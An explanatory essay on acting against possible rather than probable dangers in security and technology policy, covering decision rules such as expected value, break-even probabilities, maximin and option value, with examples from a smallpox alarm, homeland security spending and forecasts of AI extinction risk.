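# Acting on possible rather than probable futures in security and technology governance

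## What it means to act on a possible future

An insurance company that sells flood cover along a river with a century of records can work out how often the water reaches a given height and set a premium, so it acts on a probable future. A security official facing a kind of attack that has never occurred has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and acts on a merely possible future. Both spend money now because of an event that may never happen, which scholars call anticipatory action.

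Governments often act on futures that are possible rather than probable. In *Preemption, Precaution, Preparedness*, the geographer Anderson (2010) gives as examples the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which their planners meant to prevent terrorism, the culling of bird populations abroad to prepare for avian flu, and carbon trading against climate change. Defenders of such action argue that proof of some catastrophes arrives too late to be useful. Critics answer that an imagined disaster can justify almost anything. The two sides often mean different things by "acting on the possible", which has at least three meanings that lead to different decisions.

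### Possible, plausible, probable

An event is possible, as the term is used here, if present knowledge does not rule it out. Curry (2019) reports a similar definition from Gregor Betz, who wrote about climate predictions and defined possibility as consistency with the relevant background knowledge. This standard is easy to meet. For example, present knowledge does not rule out that a terrorist group will engineer a new pathogen, that it will try and fail, or that it will lose interest and disband.

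A future is plausible, rather than merely possible, when someone can describe a credible path to it from the present, even without estimating its probability. How strict to be about the path is a matter of judgement. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a study of how security planners use fiction and scenarios, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future" and would exclude stories about artificial intelligence that depend on machine-learning methods nobody has yet invented. This rule excludes many far-fetched stories, but it would also have excluded most real inventions before they appeared.

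A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event is, based on either past frequencies or a person's degree of belief. Adding detail to a scenario can make it more plausible but less probable. For example, a story in which a group steals a smallpox sample, bribes a courier and opens the vials in three shopping malls in an American city feels more credible than the simple claim that someone will release smallpox in an American city, because the story explains how it could happen. But the story can't be more probable than the claim, since the chance that A and B both happen can never exceed the chance that A happens. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the detailed story more probable the conjunction fallacy, and Montgomery and Nelson warn that the more events a scenario contains, the more likely readers will think it is.

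### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. With dice, people can calculate the chances from general principles. With house fires or deaths, they have to group similar cases and count, as the flood insurer does. The third kind is the estimate, which people make when they have no valid basis for grouping cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a situation so nearly unique that no table of similar cases exists. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

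Knight described the distinction between risk and uncertainty as a matter of degree, though later writers often treat it as a strict divide. He placed a perfectly uniform group of cases at one end and a wholly unique judgement at the other, and doubted that anyone ever meets either extreme. He also insisted that people facing a unique decision still estimate a probability, and then judge how far to trust that estimate.

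Insurers have also moved along this scale. Anderson describes a model of infectious disease from the firm Risk Management Solutions that generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, varying the virus, the place of the outbreak and the countermeasures, and then estimates losses across the set. The output has the same form as a flood premium, but it rests on hypothetical pandemics that the modellers built from virology, case studies of past epidemics and assumptions about how these combine.

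*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model that connects the main forces, the probability distributions for the main variables, or how to value the outcomes. The term also covers cases where nobody can list all the possible outcomes. This makes probabilities especially hard to assign, because they must add up to 1 across the full set of outcomes.

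Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, traces the difficulty of assigning probabilities to an incomplete list of scenarios to a 1981 paper by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick. They imagined a critic who worried only about the scenarios they had missed, and they answered by adding a catch-all category for those. That category also needs a probability. Suppose an analyst gives three named kinds of attack a combined probability of 0.95 and the catch-all 0.05, then learns of a fourth kind that seems to deserve 0.20. The first three must now share at most 0.80, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Derbyshire prefers a measure from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who rated each outcome by how surprised one would be if it happened. Degrees of surprise need not add up to a fixed total, so an analyst can add an outcome without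 changing the ratings of the others. However, the analyst cannot multiply a degree of surprise by a number of deaths and compare the result with a cost.

Derbyshire's practical example is Britain in early 2020, when the government modelled the spread of Covid-19 before imposing a strict quarantine. The models underestimated transmission, and Derbyshire cites one estimate that a quarantine one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. This is a reason not to be overconfident in early figures. It is less clearly a reason to avoid using probabilities, since a modeller who gave a range for the transmission rate wide enough to reflect the uncertainty might well have recommended acting sooner.

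### When a number should guide action

Someone can give a subjective probability for almost anything, even an unprecedented attack. In *War and Chance*, the political scientist Friedman (2019) disputes the widespread belief that such judgements are too subjective to be useful in foreign policy, and argues that officials who avoid them make worse decisions. He wants exact figures, such as 75 per cent rather than "70 to 85". A CIA review of the book calls this position more radical than that of nearly all other advocates of using numbers.

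A commenter on *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on an online forum, objects that people who cannot do better than equal odds on each outcome can still use equal odds as a legitimate probability distribution. That is true, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is "attack" and "no attack", the probability of an attack is one half, but if "attack" is split into smallpox, anthrax and nerve gas, it rises to three quarters. Planners who avoid probabilities and look for a policy that does tolerably well across many scenarios have a similar problem, because they still have to choose the scenarios. The university lecture notes *Deep Uncertainty* treat that choice as equivalent to a probability distribution.

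The dispute is mainly about when a probability estimate should determine what an official does, rather than whether an estimate exists. That depends partly on whether anyone can check the estimate. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a general who puts the chance of victory at 70 per cent and loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and a single battle cannot show which. The standard remedy is to score many such judgements together, but there is no such collection for an attack without precedent. Knight had noticed a partial solution, which is that people who cannot assess a forecast assess the forecaster by his record on other questions.

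The other consideration is whether the decision depends on the probability estimate. If one adviser says one in a hundred and another says one in ten thousand, but both estimates favour buying a vaccine, policymakers can act without resolving the disagreement. If only the higher estimate favours buying, choosing which adviser to believe determines the policy, and this is when people turn to formal decision rules that don't use probabilities.

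### Three readings and one smallpox alarm

Acting on the possible can mean treating a possibility as if it were certain. The best-known version is the "one percent doctrine" of American counterterrorism, under which a threat with a 1 per cent chance of being real calls for the same response as a certain one. It can also mean accepting that the probability is small but multiplying it by very large stakes. Or it can mean building capacity that would be useful in many different futures, without relying on any one of them.

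Suppose an intelligence service reports that someone may have released smallpox in a large city, but no one has fallen ill yet. The government could vaccinate the whole population at once, but the vaccine will seriously harm a small number of healthy people. Let *p* be the probability that the release is real, *L* the number of lives that immediate mass vaccination would save if it is, and *h* the number of people the vaccine would kill.

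An official who treats the release as certain sets *p* to 1 and vaccinates everyone as long as *L* is larger than *h*, which it surely is for smallpox. Evidence about the likelihood of a release then has no effect on the decision, so even a laboratory result that cut *p* from one half to one in a thousand would leave the order unchanged. The rule also has a consistency problem, because a false alarm is possible too, and an official who treated the false alarm as certain would vaccinate nobody. Somebody must therefore choose which possibility to treat as certain before the rule can yield an instruction.

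An official who weighs the stakes vaccinates everyone only if *p* × *L* exceeds *h*, that is, if *p* exceeds *h* / *L*. When *L* is enormous, this threshold is low, and even an improbable release may justify the campaign. But the laboratory result can now reverse the decision, so the official has a reason to order air samples and tests first, provided the delay would do little harm, and perhaps to begin vaccination with the hospital staff who would see the first cases.

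The capacity builder asks for stored vaccine, laboratories that can identify a strange virus overnight, spare hospital beds, and people who know how to trace contacts. Most of this would also be useful in an influenza pandemic, so the case for it rests on the much safer belief that some serious outbreak will come, rather than on a good estimate of how likely smallpox is. The weakness of this approach is that when the alarm comes, the official can use only what earlier governments paid for. Montgomery and Nelson recount that when former American officials played out a smallpox attack in the 2001 exercise Dark Winter, they discovered how few policy options they had and how little surge capacity the hospitals could offer.

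A government can combine the second and third approaches fairly easily. The first is hard to combine with either, because a government that treats one danger as certain has no reason to hold anything back for the others.

### Anderson's styles, practices and logics

The three readings concern how a decision maker reasons. Anderson's framework, which later critical work often borrows, is about how a future that does not exist can have effects. He divides the process into styles, practices and logics.

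A style is a way of conceiving the future in general. People have relied on good judgement to deal with fortune, and later on statistical prediction from past events. Anderson sees a third style alongside these, in which the future is a source of surprise and planners respond by imagining many possibilities, including improbable ones. He borrows the term "premediation" for this style.

Calculation, imagination and performance are practices that make a particular future present enough to act on. Calculation uses numbers, as in the 2,000 pandemics, or in the data mining that the geographer Louise Amoore has studied as a way of judging individuals. Imagination uses stories and pictures. For instance, a British government programme on infrastructure and climate change wrote four scenarios with invented histories running from 2005 to 2055, one of them a world of empty cities and clustered rural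 communities. In performance, people physically act out the future. In Dark Winter, twelve former senior officials sat as the National Security Council and working journalists questioned them at a mock press conference, so the players came away with the experience of being unprepared as well as a list of lessons.

Logics are the ways of justifying and guiding intervention, and Anderson separates them chiefly by when they step in.

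| Logic | When it intervenes | The future it addresses | How it acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | After someone has identified a threat, before the damage becomes irreversible | A named possible future | Halts or constrains a process from outside | Moratoriums on new technologies, climate mitigation |
| Preemption | Before a definite threat has formed | A potential future of high impact and low probability | Enters the conditions in which a threat might form and creates something new there | Preemptive war, making new viruses for disease control |
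| Preparedness | While the effects of an event are spreading | A generic "as if" future | Develops the capability to respond and recover | Emergency planning, protection of critical infrastructure |

The entry for preparedness can mislead because planners build the capability years ahead but intend it for use after the event begins. Preparedness closely matches the third reading. Precaution and preemption do not each match one of the other two readings in this way, because a minister can ban a chemical, or a general can plan a strike, either after weighing a small probability against large stakes or after simply assuming the worst.

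Anderson offers the table as an aid to research. His short illustrative cases show that the categories are usable, but they do not measure how often governments follow each logic or with what results. He also poses a critical question that still applies if readers dispute his categories, which is whose lives an action protects and whose it damages or abandons. In the smallpox city, the question is who gets the first doses and who is harmed by a vaccination campaign against a release that never happened.

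### Clarke's defence and Furedi's criticism

In *Worst Cases*, the American sociologist Clarke (2005) calls reasoning that starts from the worst that could happen "possibilistic thinking". He does not want it to replace probability. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he describes airline passengers who know that a crash is extremely unlikely and also know what happens when a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and he thinks it reasonable to worry about both. People buy life insurance although they will probably not die today, and we call those who go without it irresponsible. In *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), he adds the technical argument that large disasters do not supply a meaningful distribution of events, so a definition of rationality based wholly on probability theory handles them poorly.

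Clarke's technical argument is better than his examples. Life insurance is one of the most carefully calculated products, and a buyer who pays a small premium against a large loss is weighting a probability by its stakes in the ordinary way. Hurricane Katrina was, by his own account, "predictable and predicted", and officials neglected a danger that engineers understood. Neither example shows what to do when the probabilities are unknown. His practical advice comes closer to doing so. He wants resources moved down to neighbourhoods and workplaces because, in a plane crash for example, the real first responder is the passenger in the next seat. This would build the capacity to respond without requiring a forecast of the particular disaster.

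*Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* was published in 2009. In it, the British sociologist Furedi argued that thinking about what is possible does not stay in balance with thinking about what is probable. According to Furedi, the answer to what can possibly go wrong is always "everything", and people soon treat what could happen as what is likely to happen, relying on intuition instead of evidence. Furedi's main example is Iraq. In February 2002 a reporter asked the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and Rumsfeld replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi finds nearly the same phrase in a Greenpeace paper on environmental risk, and concludes that hawks and environmentalists both tend to treat ignorance as a reason to act.

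Furedi has a strong point about Rumsfeld. When a search that would probably have found weapons finds none, it lowers the probability that they exist, and a better search lowers it more. But Furedi treats different kinds of reasoning as the same. He groups President Bush's refusal to wait for threats to materialise with a European commissioner's remark that if you smell smoke, you do not wait for the house to burn down. Smoke is evidence of fire, so someone who acts on it is responding to a raised probability, as Furedi asks. He also documents a great deal of lurid language about the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000. This cannot show that the repairs were needless, because New Year's night would have been quiet whether the alarm was false or the repairs succeeded.

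Security planners have erred both by dismissing improbable events and by planning around them. Montgomery and Nelson note that American agencies had warnings before September 2001 that aircraft could be used as weapons, but did not act because they considered such a plot highly unlikely. They also report that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, an improbable event, and that such planning encouraged the hair-trigger alerts that make accidental war more likely.

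Much of Furedi's criticism is aimed at the first reading, and much of Clarke's advice fits the third, so they disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. They do disagree about whether people who set out to imagine the worst can keep in mind how likely it is. The research on fear that Montgomery and Nelson review supports Furedi on this point, since frightening scenarios lead people to neglect probability altogether. Clarke's 2008 article proposes conceptual tools for imagining the worst in a disciplined way, and his case depends on whether officials under pressure would use them.

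## The case for acting on unlikely or unmeasured dangers

Economists, lawyers and philosophers have given four main reasons for acting against a disaster that is improbable, or whose probability nobody knows. The loss may be large enough to outweigh its low probability. If there is no usable probability, it may be wise to guard against the worst outcome. If the damage would be permanent, it may be worth taking precautions now to allow time to learn more. Finally, proof of the danger may come too late to act on.

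### Large losses and small probabilities

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one in a thousand chance of losing $1 million has an expected value of minus $1,000, so someone who goes by expected value will pay up to $1,000 to remove it. The argument from large stakes applies this reasoning to losses, such as human extinction, that are so great that even a tiny cut in their probability is worth a lot. It also assumes that governments can afford some of the measures that would achieve such a cut. If so, they should pay for those measures even though the disaster will probably never happen.

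The American judge Richard Posner argued along these lines in *Catastrophe* (2004), a book about dangers such as asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and physics experiments that might go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further by counting future people. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, he used a cautious estimate of 10 quadrillion human lives still to come if humanity survives. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation.

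Expected-value reasoning is vulnerable because a large enough prize can outweigh any probability, however poorly founded. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger without a gun who offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a bargain. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain is 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet. The mugger has offered no serious evidence, and he can overcome any low probability by naming a larger reward. Anyone who can describe a big enough disaster could use the same argument on a government. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version without magic. Its mugger wants a pint in a pub, and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that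 an everyday action will affect it.

One possible reply in Bostrom's dialogue is that larger promises gain the mugger nothing if the probability of his keeping them falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises. Early on, Pascal gives the mugger a one in a thousand chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents, but he rates the chance much lower when the offer rises to 2,000 times. He loses his wallet because he later forgets to lower his estimate, keeping it at one in 10 quadrillion while the offer grows a hundredfold. Nothing guarantees, though, that honest probabilities always fall as fast as rewards rise.

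Supporters of work on existential risk have a different answer. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry from the effective altruism movement, compares the case for such work to the case for voting. One voter has a tiny chance of deciding a national election, yet few people think that someone who votes to influence the result has been tricked. The comparison is fair for dangers with some evidence behind them, because a small probability that astronomers derive from a record of impacts deserves more weight than an equally small one that somebody made up.

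### Break-even probabilities

The threshold in the smallpox example has a more general form, which covers costs in money and measures that remove only part of a risk. Let *C* be the cost of a measure, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes. If the disaster has probability *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. This equals the cost at the break-even probability:

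*p*\* = *C* / (*rL*)

If the measure costs $1 billion, the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the measure removes a tenth of the risk, *p*\* is $1 billion divided by $100 billion, or 1 per cent. Advisers who disagree about the probability then need to settle only whether it is above or below 1 per cent. Posner did a similar calculation in reverse, dividing what a government was spending against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, to find the probability that the spending implied.

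Measures can also do harm. If this one has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its expected cost rises by $500 million to $1.5 billion, and *p*\* rises to 1.5 per cent.

The calculation changes more sharply if the measure could cause the same disaster that officials want to prevent, as when a laboratory studies dangerous viruses in order to prepare for a pandemic and lets one escape. If *q* is the probability of that happening, the formula becomes:

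*p*\* = *C* / (*rL*) + *q* / *r*

As *L* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same because it does not contain *L*. With *r* at 0.1, a 0.1 per cent chance of backfiring adds a full percentage point to *p*\*, whether the loss is a trillion dollars or the whole human future. Large stakes can therefore justify ignoring the price of a measure, but not how it might backfire.

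The value of *r* is often a guess, but it strongly affects the break-even probability. If the original measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, that probability is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

### Counting the attacks

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this arithmetic to the increase in American security spending after the attacks of September 2001. They estimated the increase at $75 billion a year, leaving out private spending, passengers' lost time and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assumed that the security measures of 2001 and a more watchful public had removed half of the risk, and that the new spending had removed a further 45 per cent, an estimate they considered generous. They then asked how many attacks would have had to succeed without the new spending for it to pay for itself.

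| Loss from each attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A high estimate for a small attack, such as the attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | An upper figure for the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | The attacks of September 2001 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York | One in 30 years |

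Actual terrorism was far below this level. Mueller and Stewart report that Muslim extremists killed about 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after 2001. One study they cite estimated that airport delays and costs caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year in the United States, because some short-haul passengers drove instead of flying.

The assumed 45 per cent makes little difference for small attacks. If the new spending had removed all the remaining risk, the first figure in the table would fall only from 1,667 to 1,500. The large attacks are harder to dismiss, because the benefits of preventing different kinds of attack add up. If the nuclear attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, cutting that risk by 45 per cent would be worth $22.5 billion a year, nearly a third of the extra spending. Mueller and Stewart answer that someone who believes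 this should spend the money on stopping nuclear terrorism rather than on general protection. Their answer is good, but it doesn't settle how likely the nuclear attack is, and a record of small bombings is little help in estimating that.

They also try to infer the probability of an attack from insurance premiums. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies an annual chance of attack below one in 30,000. But insurers had returned to this market only after the government agreed to share large losses, so the premium may understate the risk.

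According to Mueller and Stewart, the Department of Homeland Security often neglected probability when it ranked targets. It scored vulnerability and consequences together out of 80 and likelihood out of 20, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore outrank one that terrorists were certain to attack. Multiplying the scores would have given the first target a risk of zero.

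The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "probability neglect", argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on the bad outcome rather than on how unlikely it is, and demand a larger government response than the risk warrants. He cites a 2001 experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and only $10 when it was 99 per cent. To avoid losing $20, people offered $1 when the chance of the loss was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent.

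Sunstein's point is a warning about how people use the argument from large stakes. If a vivid disaster frightens people almost equally at 1 per cent and at 99 per cent, officials can learn little from public alarm about whether *p* exceeds *p*\*. They can still multiply the disaster's probability by its harm if they have estimates of both.

### Estimates of extinction from artificial intelligence

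The main issue in the debate over artificial intelligence is whether estimates of the danger are reliable enough to guide policy. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no existing estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction meets that standard. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI forecasters have no comparable past cases or theory, so they rely on personal judgement.

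Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

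Past accuracy does not show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, using the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Yet if a measure's break-even probability were slightly below 1 per cent, the second forecaster would support it against every danger anyone could describe.

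They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would therefore oppose restrictions on AI development and look for policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

A commenter on the essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Refusing to state a probability also doesn't remove it from the decision, because a government that turns down a measure with a break-even probability of 1 per cent is acting as if the probability were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies on those who want to restrict freedom. This is reasonable for a ban on AI development, but much less so for a cheap measure such as safety testing.

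A second commenter raises a problem with estimating *r*. With asteroids, analysts can estimate the risk if nobody does anything, and then how much a measure would reduce it. With AI, it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. This complicates any estimate of a particular safety policy's effect, including an estimate of zero.

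In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that a single probability suits this subject badly, but wants to replace it with better numbers. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the "Belief" that a star will come up is 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the "Plausibility" of a star (a technical term here) is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides they have seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures how much they don't know about the die.

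For AI, this means asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert who says "25 per cent" might mean that the evidence is 25 per cent for and 75 per cent against, with no ignorance. The expert might instead mean that it is 0.1 per cent for and 0.3 per cent against, with ignorance about the remaining 99.6 per cent. The ratio is the same, but Lohn points out that the two answers mean very different things to a policymaker. The second gives a Belief of 0.1 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent. A break-even probability of 1 per cent falls between them, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to act, and the official also needs a rule for dealing with ignorance.

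### Choosing the least bad worst case

The best-known rule of this kind is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The argument for it is that nobody can average over outcomes without knowing how likely they are, and that if one outcome is unbearable, the sensible aim is to make sure it cannot happen. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that could support this rule: treating unknown probabilities as if they were unfavourable, and giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

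Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin, the New Yorker should take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

Harsanyi's target was the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to defend his principles of justice. Rawls did not recommend the rule for every choice, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned his restrictions into a limited principle of precaution in 2006. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives Gardiner's four conditions:

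- The probabilities are unknown or very unreliable.
- The decision makers care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The Chicago job does not meet the first two conditions, because airlines have accident records and the New Yorker cares a lot about the better job. Gardiner thinks climate change meets all four, partly because the estimated cost of stabilising emissions, about 2 per cent of world output, seems small compared with the possible losses.

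These conditions answer Harsanyi's example, but the last is in tension with the first. Calling a threat realistic already involves a rough judgment that it is not too unlikely. The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate realism from likelihood by testing whether a threat is scientifically plausible, using criteria such as coherence with other knowledge and analogy with past cases. He accepts that a threat could pass this test and still be almost impossible. But then it is hard to see why anyone should make large sacrifices to avoid it.

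Maximin competes with other decision rules that also need no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and officials could add iron acetate to the water. The chemical would do some harm to land animals, which counts as −5, while the death of the lake counts as −12. Scientists hold three different opinions about what would happen.

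| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, officials should do nothing, because the worst result is then −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best that officials could have achieved if they had known which opinion was right. Doing nothing could leave them 7 points short of that best result and adding the chemical only 5, so under this rule they should add it. Hansson defends maximin as the truly cautious choice, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it takes account of missed benefits. A rough probability would help more than either rule. Adding the chemical is better on average only if the first opinion has more than a 5 in 12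 chance (about 42 per cent) of being right, and the officials may well have a view on whether it does.

If both options could end equally badly, maximin gives no guidance. For example, a government might fear extinction from a new technology and also from another danger that the technology could have prevented. Sunstein raises a similar objection to the precautionary principle in general. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some formal versions of the principle also conflict with standard requirements of rational choice. Defenders hoped that these results would not apply under deep uncertainty, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to such cases. *There is no core to precaution* criticises Gardiner's attempt to find a single rule and argues that a varied set of practices from navigation better matches people's judgements about precaution.

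Maximin is most convincing when Gardiner's second condition clearly holds, meaning that people give up little they care about by choosing the safe option. The break-even probability is usually low then too, so someone who goes by expected value will often make the same choice.

### Paying to keep options open

An irreversible loss gives even someone who cares only about expected value a reason for caution. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 paper about developing natural areas. An owner who waits can still drain a marsh later, but may never be able to restore it once it is drained. If people expect to learn more about what the marsh is worth, draining it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open.

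Suppose a government is considering whether to release an engineered insect that it could never recall. The insect is equally likely to be harmless and bring a benefit of $100 million or to cause a net loss of $60 million. Releasing it now has an expected value of $20 million. Now suppose a year of study would show whether the insect is harmless, but the delay would reduce the benefit to $90 million. The government would then release the insect only if it was harmless, so waiting has an expected value of $45 million before the cost of the study. Waiting is therefore better if the study costs less than $25 million.

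This result depends on the government learning something during the year. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting would only postpone a gamble worth taking. A moratorium that also stops the research therefore undermines the main reason for having it. The result also depends on the release being irreversible. If officials could recall a harmful insect after a year at a total loss of $5 million, releasing it at once would be worth $47.5 million, more than waiting.

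Precautions can also be irreversible. In the smallpox alarm, mass vaccination would kill some healthy people, even if the alarm turned out to be false. A preventive war is an even clearer case. Inaction can do permanent damage too. If the engineered insect would suppress malaria, people will die of the disease during the year of study.

Defenders of option value can reply that these losses belong in the calculation too. In the example, waiting is no longer the better choice if the delay reduces the benefit below $40 million. Defenders can also look for precautions that are easy to reverse, such as a small trial on an island or a moratorium that expires unless legislators renew it. The argument favours whichever course leaves more valuable choices open. Sometimes that means going ahead, so the argument does not create a general presumption in favour of delay.

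### Fear as a guide, and disaster as fate

Waiting to learn is a bad plan if the decisive evidence is the disaster itself. Asbestos is a common example, because regulators did little while its link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time it was proven, it was too late to prevent much of the harm. The philosopher Hans Jonas built a general argument on this problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He reasoned that modern technology lets people cause effects they cannot foresee, and that people tend to recognise what they value only when they imagine losing it. He concluded that they should follow a "heuristic of fear", picturing what could go wrong and giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones.

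John Harris and Søren Holm object, as the Internet Encyclopedia reports, that people who systematically discount the evidence on one side will form distorted beliefs, which could do more harm than good in the long run. The philosopher Stephen John offers a possible reply, which is that science done for regulation is mainly meant to avoid harm, while ordinary science is meant to find the truth, so the two may reasonably use different standards of evidence.

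Regulators can be careful without distorting their beliefs. An official who thinks that a chemical has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster can restrict it if the break-even probability is 0.2 per cent, without pretending that the chance is 5 per cent. Raising the probability because the loss would be terrible, and then multiplying it by that loss, counts the severity of the loss twice. Jonas's advice is much safer as a guide to what researchers should investigate, because fear of a disaster can prompt a study without determining its findings.

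The French philosopher Dupuy argues in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that people often fail to act on dangers they know about because they do not really believe what they know. His example is global warming, which people had known about for more than a quarter of a century. He illustrates the problem with a story by Günther Anders about Noah, whose neighbours have stopped listening to his warnings. Noah dresses in mourning and tells them that many people have died. When they ask who, he says that they are the dead, and when they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark so that his prediction "may become false".

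This leads Dupuy to an approach he calls enlightened doomsaying. He thinks that a disaster that is only one possibility among many will never seem real enough to make people act. He wants them instead to treat it as part of a fixed future, imagine themselves living after it, and look back at the present from there. In this way of thinking, time is a loop in which the present and the future affect each other.

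Taken literally, this is inconsistent. Dupuy says that in looped time the future is as fixed as the past, and that an event in neither is impossible. If the ark saves everyone, then their deaths by drowning were never possible, and there was nothing to prevent. If their deaths are fixed, the ark can't save them. Dupuy, who openly calls his position paradoxical, answers that a disaster becomes inevitable only once it has happened, as people feel about Oedipus killing his father, and that until then it might not occur. Childs (2025), in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, notes that Dupuy builds on the philosopher Henri Bergson, who thought that an event creates its own possibility when it occurs. But then a prophet who announces the disaster as a settled fact is saying something that isn't yet true. In other writings Dupuy allows that the disaster must remain possible as an accident, which seems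 very close to the small probability and huge loss of the first argument.

Planners can imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what they would then wish they had done. This method is coherent and does not depend on any theory of time. It may well make a danger feel more real, but it does not show how likely the danger is. Given what Sunstein says about vivid outcomes, it may make people worse at judging that likelihood.

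The prophet may also lose credibility, because people who heed the warning may mock the person who gave it if nothing happens. Dupuy quotes Jonas's defence of such alarmists: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." That is true of some of them, but when nothing happens, as with the computer fears of 2000, the outcome alone cannot show whether the warning averted a disaster or the danger was never real. Deciding that takes separate evidence of the danger, such as the report in Anders's story from a roofer, who arrives after the carpenter and says it is already raining over the mountains.

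## Written scenarios of possible futures

Planners can write scenarios for disasters they cannot predict. A scenario is a structured account of one way events could unfold, not a prediction that they will. Reading one can help officials see what they would have to decide, and when. It can also convince them that the events are likelier than they are, so a scenario's usefulness depends heavily on whether readers can learn from it without believing it will happen.

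### How planners build a scenario

Suppose a health ministry wants to know what vaccines and laboratories it will need in fifteen years. Its planners first list the driving forces, the developments that will shape the answer, such as an ageing population, the price of machines that make DNA, and how openly governments share news of outbreaks. The population will almost certainly age, so every scenario includes that. The planners then pick two forces that are both important and uncertain. For example, the machines might become cheap or stay expensive, and governments might share news of outbreaks or hide it. This gives four combinations, each of which becomes the setting for a scenario.

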